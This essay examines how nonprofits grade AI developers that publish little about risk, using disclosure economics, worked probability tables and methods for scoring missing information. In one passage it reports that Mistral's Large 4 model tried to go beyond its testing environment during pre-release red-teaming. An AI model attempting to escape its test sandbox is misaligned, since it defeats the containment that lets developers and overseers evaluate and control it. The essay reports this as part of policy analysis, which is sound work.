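# Assessing AI developers that publish little about risk, and the disclosure norms that would allow comparison

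## Risk documentation and the companies that publish little

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. The severe risks they plan for include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Outsiders learn how a company handles these risks mainly from what it publishes, and some companies publish far more than others. Several nonprofits now rate developers on risk management, and they must decide how to grade a company that has published almost nothing about it.

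SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded six AI companies in its first ratings, in October 2024. Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, and xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the Grok models, came last with 0. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said xAI scored so low because it had barely published anything about risk management (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*).

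SaferAI gave xAI a zero without testing Grok. TIME, which ran Chow's article, had to correct it to say that the researchers had assessed the companies' procedures for red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws) and had done no red teaming themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI study, reports that the first round of grading drew on all publicly available documents. Campos told Chow he hoped xAI would "publish something in the next six months" so that SaferAI could update the grade. Since a new document could raise the grade, it at least partly measured what xAI had published. The evidence behind the zero doesn't show whether xAI had nobody working on catastrophic risk in 2024 or had a competent team that wrote nothing for the public.

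### The documents

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures, limits and governs severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks center on a conditional promise, in which the company describes a dangerous capability, commits to testing for it, and sets out the protections it will have in place if a model has that capability.

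Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

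Not every framework goes this far, so having one is a rather low bar. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include some protections at deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Only nine set capability thresholds; those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA do not. Eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, because a test that doesn't do this can make the model look safer than it is.

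A system card, or model card, reports a particular model's tests, limits and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues treat a company's framework as a standing commitment and the card as a record of what the company did once. Their example is the open-ended red teaming that Anthropic described in 2022. If the current framework does not mention it, a rater cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it or whether it was an experiment that ended.

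Risk reports give a company's own assessment of the danger its models pose at a given time, and they can cover models that only its staff use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies twice a year, reports that Anthropic's framework provides for external reviews of its risk reports, and that Meta's provides for a report on internal use, which Meta will summarise for the relevant authorities "as appropriate". Incident reports record what went wrong or how people misused a model. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published accounts of malicious uses that it disrupted, but it told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body.

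Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that included publishing a framework, and four more joined later. A signatory that still has no published framework has therefore left a commitment unfulfilled, rather than merely not done what a few competitors had. California and the European Union have since introduced legal requirements as well. Companies writing a framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is in the public domain. It was written for a hypothetical developer and is based mainly on the EU's code of practice.

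### Who has published

METR and Stelling et al. list the same twelve companies as having published, all of them Seoul signatories. Stelling et al. also name six signatories that had not published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two of the twenty signatories appear on neither list. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

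The Future of Life Institute checked nine companies again, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table combines the three sources and gives the date of the latest evidence for each company, since any company could have published something afterwards.

| Company | Seoul pledge | Published framework | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
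| OpenAI | Signed | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| Meta | Signed | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| xAI | Signed | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
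| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA | Signed | One each | METR, December 2025 |
| Mistral, Z.ai | Signed | None | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | Signed | None | METR, December 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Not signed | None | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Not established | None on METR's list | METR, December 2025 |

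Among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, those without frameworks still had none. The others kept revising their frameworks but did not always strengthen them. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold.

An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The summer 2026 edition lists it as not published, which agrees with Stelling and colleagues and is probably correct. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all signed a different set of commitments, from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Under these, companies should strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Signing a general pledge falls short of publishing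 one's own procedures, and the Future of Life Institute includes these commitments for reference only.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is the hardest to classify. It is not on METR's list of publishers, Stelling and colleagues do not name it among the signatories in default, and the Future of Life Institute did not grade it. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reported in October 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 44 on a general index of model ability, against 38 for Mistral's newest model. A model from Xiaomi scored 46, and the Institute did not grade Xiaomi either. The Institute chose the nine companies it graded partly from an April 2026 leaderboard. A developer can evidently be among the leaders in model ability and have no grade, which attracts much less attention than a failing grade.

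### What a rating may claim to measure

A rating can measure how much a company discloses, what it commits to, what it does, or how dangerous its models are. Most of the evidence behind low grades concerns disclosure and commitments, though people tend to read a low grade as meaning that the company's models are dangerous.

Disclosure is the easiest aspect to score. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that rates developers on openness, gives Mistral 0 in its *Mistral Transparency Report* for disclosure of how it acquires training data, because Mistral's stated policy is "We do not communicate on our training datasets." That score is well founded, and it reflects only the company's refusal to disclose, not the quality of the data.

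Stelling and colleagues score only the commitments in companies' frameworks, and they give "we will" more credit than "we may consider". A company's conduct can differ from its framework. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A draft of that framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final version, of August 2025, left them out. By then xAI had a framework and had earned some credit for it, so on paper it had answered the complaint of October 2024. But readers cannot tell from the framework alone whether xAI was managing risk any better.

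A developer with good risk documentation can have more dangerous models than one with poor documentation. Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the 2026 index, but the same Future of Life Institute report describes its Mythos system as having found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, across virtually every major operating system and browser, and written working exploits for them. The best-documented developer had built one of the most hazardous systems anyone had described. A company with poor documents and a weak model may pose little danger for now.

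A model's risk depends on what it will do for a stranger as well as what it can do. In one cyber test, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. Tom's Hardware reported that Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The latter two are competent at security work, but they declined some of the tasks, and Mistral itself attributes their near-zero scores to refusals. Mistral presents its own model's willingness as an advantage for defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, but that willingness would also be useful to an attacker.

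After the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine in July 2026, the company told AFP (*Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*) that the method suits closed models and penalises open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mistral argued that the businesses deploying an open-weight model decide how to calibrate it and can build the safety controls their situation calls for. The complaint has some merit, because a rater who gives points for monitoring users will mark down any developer that releases its model's weights.

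However, the argument does not apply to the missing framework. The developer alone decides whether to release the weights, and that decision is its last chance to hold anything back. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, as saying at the release that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". A framework would set out what Mistral checks before release and which result would stop it. Such a framework can cover open release, as Meta's does, by treating it as one of several kinds of deployment. AFP noted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which all ranked above Mistral, also publish many open-weight models.

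### What silence may mean

A company that publishes nothing about a risk may have done no work on it, kept its work private, or shared that work only with a government. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

It is very hard for outsiders to establish that a company has done no work on risk. The Institute writes that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. This fairly describes the public record, but the record would be the same if xAI had a team it never mentioned.

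Risk work done in private is easier to demonstrate, because some of it becomes public. On 6 October 2026 Mistral announced a preview of Large 4 and wrote that, before releasing the weights, it was red-teaming the model with cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities, who had a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. It released the weights on 29 October. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports that, between those dates, Stock told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and been able to prevent it. At the release, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted its safeguards accordingly.

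Mistral had no published framework as of June but was running pre-release tests in October, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the missing framework that the company was doing no work on risk. It is hard to judge how much credit the tests deserve, because Stock's remark to a news agency leaves out how often the model tried to get out, what stopped it, and what result would have led Mistral to withhold the weights.

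Reporting to governments is the least visible form of disclosure. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. Regulators in Beijing may therefore hold a lot of information about DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai that nobody else has seen. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these duties concern the control of information and are not directly tied to catastrophic risk, so even extensive reports could contain nothing about biological weapons.

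Signatories of the EU's code of practice must supply a framework to the EU AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain, but this does not make the framework public. Mistral has signed the code and told AFP that it complies with the EU's AI law, so it may well have a framework that officials have read and the public has not. Even this is uncertain, because the duty applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", and news.at could not tell from the company's documents how Large 4 is classified. The law presumes systemic risk when a developer uses a very large amount of computing power in training.

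How much a company discloses also depends on who is asking. Z.ai has no published framework, but it answered the Future of Life Institute's April 2026 questionnaire. xAI, which has a framework, did not reply for the first time since the institute's index began.

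## What can be inferred when a company says nothing

Two economics papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet about quality, because buyers will assume the worst. If those conditions held for AI developers, SaferAI's score of zero for xAI would have been a sound estimate of the company's practices as well as its publications. They hold only partly, so the strength of the inference varies a good deal between companies and between missing documents.

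### The unravelling argument

Suppose four AI companies have safety practices of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it for free. The audience, which might be customers or investors, can't see quality directly and rewards each company according to a best guess of its quality.

If all four stay silent, the audience's best guess for each is the average, 2.5. Company 4 can get a higher rating by publishing, so it does. The audience then knows that the three silent companies average 2, so Company 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 1.5, so Company 2 publishes as well. Company 1 is now the only silent one, and the audience rates it at 1 whether it publishes or not. Economists call this process unravelling.

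The argument works even when a seller has no competitors. In Grossman's example, a single seller of boxes of apples may leave the label blank or write something vague, but may not lie. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Buyers can work this out without past experience of the seller by considering what someone with more apples would have written. The same reasoning applies to vague promises in a safety framework. A company that says it "may consider" outside testing is probably not planning to do much of it.

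Milgrom studied a salesman who may conceal any of the data he has about a product but may not misreport it. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. In a version where the buyer has time for only a few items, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest item reported. Someone reading a system card that gives five results from twenty comparable tests could reason the same way about the other fifteen.

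Both proofs assume that disclosure costs nothing and that the audience can check whatever the company discloses. Milgrom's buyer can even verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." They also assume that the audience knows the company has the information, draws the right conclusion from silence, and rewards companies for quality.

### Why better companies might stay silent

Grossman warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey, restates Verrecchia's 1983 result for that case. Companies with good enough news disclose it despite the cost, and the others stay silent even though the audience thinks less of them for it. Verrecchia considers the most compelling cost to be that of giving away proprietary information, which competitors could use.

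Suppose publishing lowers each of the four companies' payoffs by 0.75. Company 4 publishes because it gets 3.25 by doing so and 2.5 by staying silent. Company 3 then publishes too, because it gets 2.25 rather than 2. But Company 2 would get only 1.25 by publishing, less than the 1.5 average of the two companies still silent, so it stays silent. Unravelling stops halfway, and an audience that assumes the worst about every silent company underrates Company 2.

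Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, write the general condition as

P(∅) = E(x | x < P(∅) + c)

where x is a company's quality, c is its cost of disclosure and P(∅) is the value that the audience places on silence. In words, silence is worth the average quality of the companies that prefer it. With a cost of 0.75, the equation holds when silence is worth 1.5 and Companies 1 and 2 are both silent. It also holds when silence is worth 1 and only Company 1 is silent, because Company 2 would rather pay 0.75 than accept a rating of 1. The same cost can therefore lead to more disclosure or less, depending on how harshly the audience already treats silence.

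The cost of disclosure does not always stop the unravelling. Bertomeu and colleagues note that if some silent companies may be extremely bad, the audience's average estimate of silent companies can fall so low that even moderately bad companies disclose despite the cost. This could matter for catastrophic risk, where the worst developer might be far worse than the typical one, but only if the audience takes that possibility seriously.

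Dye (*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, 1985) asked why managers would withhold information when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One answer, which Verrecchia credits to Dye and others in a survey, is that the audience can't tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose.

Suppose there are eight companies, two at each quality level from 1 to 4, and one in each pair has never assessed its own practices. Those four have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 2.5. The assessed companies of quality 1 and 2 can stay silent too, and outsiders can't tell them apart from the other four. Two-thirds of the six silent companies are therefore concealing nothing. The average quality of the six is about 2.2, which is higher than the rating of 2 that the assessed company of quality 2 would get by publishing.

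The numbers would be the same if the four companies knew their quality but something outsiders can't see, such as a contract or a cautious legal department, stopped them from publishing. Bertomeu and colleagues prove this equivalence in general, treating ignorance as an infinite disclosure cost. They also fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied a lot between firms. Managers had volunteered a substantial amount of bad news, which the classical models rule out. Earnings forecasts are very different from AI safety disclosures, but the result makes it harder to assume that every silent company could have published as easily as its rivals.

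The cost of disclosure also has to be compared with what a company gains when people believe it. Suppose the audience's reward rises by only 0.1 for each point of quality. Company 4 then gains just 0.15 by revealing itself, so a cost of 0.25 is enough to keep all four companies silent, and the audience can infer nothing about their quality from that silence.

Harbaugh and To (2005) describe a case in which announcing good news makes a company look bad. If the audience has some information of its own, the weakest companies that can truthfully announce the news are the most eager to do so, and a company with a high reputation may prefer to stay silent. Having a third party report the news avoids this problem. The effect doesn't seem to explain missing safety frameworks, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have strong reputations, all publish one. It might explain why a leading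 company doesn't mention a minor precaution that everyone takes.

All of these models treat silence as a decision. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to safety frameworks, considers whether it may instead be an oversight. People who write a changelog know which changes they intended and miss those they weren't paying attention to. That would leave gaps in the record, but it wouldn't make one kind of change more likely to be omitted than another. The study also cites Liang and colleagues, who examined 32,111 model cards and found that developers had filled them in very unevenly. An isolated gap may well be an oversight, but that explanation is much less convincing if most of what a company leaves out would have been bad news.

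### Audiences that are not sceptical enough

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or its absence. The experimenters also asked senders what they thought receivers would do, and compared receivers' actions with their stated beliefs.

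Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have hidden bad news because they correctly expected many receivers not to be sceptical enough.

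Suppose again that disclosure is free for the four companies, but three-quarters of the audience treat a silent company as average and rate it at 2.5. The other quarter reason correctly and, if Companies 1 and 2 are silent, rate each at 1.5. The audience's average rating of a silent company is then 2.25. Company 2 would get only 2 by publishing, so it stays silent. Company 1 gains more from silence, with a rating 1.25 higher than its practices deserve.

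A careful reader can still infer that the two silent companies are the worst, because Companies 3 and 4 have every reason to disclose. A gullible audience reduces the pressure to disclose, but silence is still a bad sign. Hidden drawbacks to disclosure are a bigger problem for the reader, because they lead good companies to stay silent too.

People who follow AI safety are probably more suspicious than the receivers in a laboratory game, and professional raters certainly are. But they get very little feedback. A reader who wrongly gives a silent developer the benefit of the doubt may never find out, because the disasters the missing document would have covered are rare and may never happen.

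### How much a missing document shifts the odds

Suppose that 50 of 100 firms have adequate practices. If 90% of the adequate firms and 30% of the inadequate ones publish a framework, 5 adequate firms and 35 inadequate ones are silent. A silent firm then has a 5 in 40, or 12.5%, chance of being adequate.

Now suppose that only 50% of adequate firms publish. Then 25 of the 60 silent firms are adequate, so the chance that a silent firm is adequate rises to 42%, even though the inadequate firms behave as before. To interpret silence, an outsider therefore needs to know how often adequate firms are silent, and a list of inadequate firms that published nothing doesn't include that information.

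The table gives these two cases and three others, always with half of all firms adequate.

| Adequate firms that publish | Inadequate firms that publish | All firms that publish | Chance that a silent firm is adequate | Chance that a publishing firm is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% | 37.5% | 58% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 42% | 63% |
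| 20% | 10% | 15% | 47% | 67% |

In each of the top three rows, 60% of firms publish, the same share as the Seoul signatories that had published a framework by December 2025 (twelve out of twenty). That overall rate is compatible with silence being damning, mildly suspicious or meaningless. Choosing between the rows would require a measure of companies' practices that doesn't depend on what they publish.

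The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. If only 20% of firms had adequate practices, a silent firm would have a 15% chance of being adequate under the publication rates in the fourth row, rather than 42%. Most of that pessimism would come from the low starting figure, since silence would lower the estimate only from 20% to 15%.

### How well AI developers fit the assumptions

A missing safety framework is stronger evidence of poor practice than a system card with little detail. A basic framework takes little effort to publish, since a newcomer can study a dozen published examples and copy METR's template for free. Much of its content, such as who may halt a release, is of little use to a competitor. The details in a system card are more sensitive. Detailed test results can reveal how a company trains its models, and a precise account of safeguards could help people evade them,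 so a good company has a decent reason to withhold some of this information.

Critics can also quote a company's published commitments against it, as xAI found when it released Grok 4 without a model card. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer not to publish a framework, particularly if they think a court might treat it as binding. But this risk is smaller for a company that expects to keep its commitments, so silence for fear of having to honour them is still some evidence of worse practices.

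Companies had little legal duty to publish until California and the European Union introduced their requirements. Where the law does require publication, a missing document has fewer innocent explanations, though it isn't proof of anything. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models firms that weigh whether to comply with a duty to disclose, even though they face penalties if caught. The duty may also not apply to a company, which might be the case for Mistral if Large 4 does not count as posing systemic risk.

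Ignorance is a poor excuse for silence on most of what raters want to know, because a company surely knows whether it has a framework, a safety team or a rule for stopping a release. It may not know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because it never ran the test. Its silence then doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, but failing to run the test is itself bad risk management. In Dye's argument, companies with nothing to disclose could be as good as any others, but an AI developer with nothing to disclose about severe risks usually should have had something.

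Outsiders can check that a framework exists much more easily than they can check that a company follows it. Grossman excluded such hard-to-verify claims from his main result, giving the example of a doctor who says he is the best in the world at treating ulcers. When promises are hard to check, companies with poor practices can publish good promises. If 60% of inadequate firms did so, instead of the 30% in the top row of the table, a published framework would raise the estimated probability of adequate practices only from 50% to 60%.

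Grossman's remedy was a warranty against some failure that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a promise to pay for any harm its model causes. This might work quite well for ordinary harms, but the promise would be worth little in a catastrophe because the company probably could not afford to keep it.

The assumption that the audience rewards quality may fit worst. A business choosing a coding assistant has little to gain from the developer's tests for biological weapons, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Regulators and prospective employees may care more. But if customers are mostly indifferent, even a modest cost could keep a responsible developer from disclosing, as it did Company 4.

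Disclosure customs also differ between countries. None of the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had published a framework. If hardly any companies in a country publish, whatever their practices, an outsider learns little about a company's practices from its silence. The bottom row of the table is meant to resemble this situation. A rater who assumed the top row instead would put a silent firm's chance of being adequate at 12.5% when the actual chance was 47%. However, a custom of silence is not evidence of good practices, because it leaves the outsider with whatever estimate they had before looking, which may have been low.

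### Which silences are informative

Grossman noted that a buyer who cares about only a few specific facts can ask for them. A direct question removes several innocent explanations for silence. The company can't have overlooked the subject, and it can often answer in a sentence without revealing anything useful to a competitor. If a developer won't say, when asked, whether it tests for help with biological weapons before a release, that is stronger evidence than if a forty-page document leaves it out. The evidence is stronger still if the company's competitors have answered.

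Silence is also informative when a company has already shown that it could disclose the information. xAI's draft framework, for example, included capability thresholds that Grok 4 would have exceeded, but xAI later dropped them. It plainly had the information. It may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, but explaining that would have taken almost no effort. An unfavourable reading is therefore reasonable, and it doesn't depend on any general view about how often good companies publish.

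A missing framework counts more heavily against a company that signed the Seoul commitments, because it promised to publish one. Companies with good practices should mostly keep such a promise, so signatories belong nearer the top row of the table than companies that signed nothing. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and operate where publication is unusual, so the lack of a framework is weaker evidence about their practices. The Future of Life Institute did not grade Xiaomi or Moonshot, so outsiders may not have pressed them very hard for information.

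How much a company's silence reveals also depends on the question. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments and could have written a basic framework with little effort, so its missing framework is fairly good evidence that it had no release rule it wanted the public to judge. It is poor evidence about whether Mistral tested its models, as the red-teaming of Large 4 showed.

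## Scores built from published documents

A rater who gives each company a single score has to decide how to treat information a company hasn't provided. Raters have scored missing information as zero, left out companies that didn't provide it, or searched the public record and filled in the answers themselves. This choice can heavily affect a company's score, and even its place in a ranking.

### How blanks change a score

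Suppose a rater checks ten indicators, such as whether a company tests its models' ability to help with biological weapons. Public documents show that Company A meets two of the ten and fails one, but they contain nothing about the other seven.

Suppose Company A's published documents show that it meets two of ten indicators and fails one, but don't contain enough information to judge the other seven. If the rater counts the seven unknowns as zero, the company scores 20%. If the rater leaves them out, it scores 67%, because it meets two of the three known indicators. If the rater shows the uncertainty, the score is a range from 20% to 90%, because the company could meet anywhere from none to all of the seven.

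Company B has published an answer for all ten indicators, and it meets five.

| Treatment of unknown indicators | Company A | Company B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 20% | 50% | Company B |
| Ignore them | 67% | 50% | Company A |
| Show the possible range | 20% to 90% | 50% | Undecided |

The public record doesn't show whether Company A meets seven of the indicators. Meeting just three of them would raise its score to match Company B's.

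Company A meets two of ten indicators, reports failing one, and publishes nothing about the other seven. If unknowns are ignored, it scores 67%, but it would have scored 100% had it not disclosed the failure. This method therefore gives companies a reason to hide their failures. Counting unknowns as zero removes that incentive, but gives no credit for admitting a failure. Company A then scores 20%, and someone who sees only that score can't tell whether it fails eight indicators or has never discussed seven of them.

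A rater could instead estimate the unknowns. If silent companies typically met 30% of indicators like these, Company A's expected score would be 41%. But nobody knows the true share, because it depends on how often companies with good practices stay silent. The seven unknowns are also likely to be correlated, since a company with a capable safety team may meet most of them while one without may meet none. Company A could therefore easily be near either end of the range, which a score of 41% would not show.

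The range is the most accurate of these summaries but the least convenient, since a score of "20% to 90%" doesn't help much in choosing between two companies. SaferAI and the other raters discussed here have generally published single figures.

### Scoring silence as zero

SaferAI scored a lack of disclosure as zero in October 2024, when it gave xAI 0 out of 5. Its researchers examined companies' red-teaming procedures and their strategies for modelling threats and reducing risk. According to Chow, they rated Anthropic's risk management "moderate", OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's "weak", and Meta's and Mistral's "very weak".

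A good argument for grading this way is that the company holds the missing information and can correct an unfair zero by publishing it. Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that he hoped AI companies would adopt some of the principles of nuclear power, biosafety and aviation. In those industries an operator generally has to show that a plant or an aircraft is safe before using it, so missing evidence counts against the operator. A regulator who applied the same rule to AI wouldn't need to know whether xAI had done good work in private. Campos also hoped that the ratings would push companies to improve their internal processes, and a zero probably gives them more reason to do so than a blank.

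The label "very weak" is a problem because it describes a company's practices rather than its publications. Applying it to Company A presents the bottom of the range as though the rater had observed it. "Not demonstrated" would have been more accurate and would have reflected almost as badly on the company.

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, endorsed SaferAI's ratings with the remark, "We can't let them grade their own homework." A rating built from published documents solves only part of that problem, because the companies still choose what to publish.

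### Leaving out companies without a framework

By July 2025, SaferAI had switched to scoring only companies' safety frameworks, against 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Stelling and colleagues applied 65 weighted criteria to the twelve frameworks that Seoul signatories had published, and gave three reasons for ignoring all other documents.

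There were three reasons to score only the companies' frameworks. The first was that only a framework is a standing commitment. The second was that companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so scoring everything could favour the larger ones, which have more places to mention any given practice. The third was that model cards are hard to score consistently because they vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

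The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. One criterion is whether the framework sets out the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A qualitative description, such as a scenario, is enough.

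A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. It gets 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a moderate one with important gaps, and 75% for a substantial one with minor gaps. Comprehensive detail gets 90%, and the highest possible standard gets 100%. The steps are smaller at the two ends because the researchers wanted to separate a practice that a company never mentions from one it mentions in passing.

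Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the scale is deliberately demanding because its criteria adapt practices that other industries have had decades to develop. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The study's table of scores omits Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek because they had no framework to score, and a footnote lists them instead. Mistral, rated "very weak" in 2024, now had no score, while Cohere, which had published a framework, came last. This may discourage companies from publishing a thin framework, since doing so would move them from no score to a very low one.

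On the study's scale, a company with no framework would presumably score 0% throughout, because it mentions none of the 65 practices. If the six Seoul signatories listed in the footnote as having published nothing had each received 0%, the median would have fallen from 18% to 13.5%. The published median therefore covers only companies that kept their promise to publish, and gives too favourable a picture of signatories in general.

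Even when an assessment excludes companies that publish no framework, the scores of the rest are still affected by what their frameworks leave out. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Several of the twelve are large listed companies, which normally have internal auditors. A zero means that the company's framework gives internal auditors no role, though they may have one in practice.

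A low score for justifying exclusions doesn't show whether a company gave a poor reason or none. Cohere's framework excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves. Cohere argues that studies of whether these capabilities will arise and cause harm are methodologically immature. It scored no more than 10% on this criterion, as did every other company except Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. The researchers may well have been right to find Cohere's reasons thin.

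Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate companies with strong internal practices but sparse documents, and overrate companies that make detailed promises and don't keep them. They say that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. They defend the method by arguing that the criteria cover things a company ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a judgement of a document.

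xAI's scores show how far a document can differ from a company's record. Its framework scored 21% on analysing and evaluating risk, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. It scored 22% on identifying risks, level with Google DeepMind and close to Anthropic's 26%, partly because it described concretely how harm might occur. It did much worse on treating risk, scoring 5%. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, but the method would not have lowered its marks for this.

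A company's commitments may be inadequate even if it keeps them. The researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company could score well for setting a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the necessary expertise.

Some of the scale's wording could lead readers to think that SaferAI had looked inside the companies. The description of the 100% mark includes the phrase "Implementation is exemplary", although the researchers read only what companies said they would do. Semafor accordingly told its readers, under a headline about companies' practices, that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

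SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the researchers scored G42 generously.

The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment had closed.

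### Filling in the answers for silent companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford, measures how much companies disclose about their general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. They wrote reports themselves for six that had not: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They chose these six because "some key companies" had sent nothing (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

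The researchers searched each of the six companies' websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. A Chinese-speaking author handled material that DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published in English. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude also searched the same kinds of sources. The researchers combined the two sets of findings and checked the agent's by hand, because some of them looked relevant but were not.

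Comparing the two searches gives some idea of how often a careful rater overlooks published information and concludes that a company has disclosed nothing. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on 8. The researchers did better on training data and computing power, where the answer tends to be deep in a long document. The agent did better on how companies distribute their models and monitor their use, where the information is scattered over many pages. In that area, it found extra material about Mistral on 12 indicators and about Alibaba on 14.

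Not every find would have earned a point, but people who knew the subject well and spent weeks searching still overlooked quite a lot. A rater who spends an afternoon on a company's website and reports "no evidence" of a practice may well have missed the evidence.

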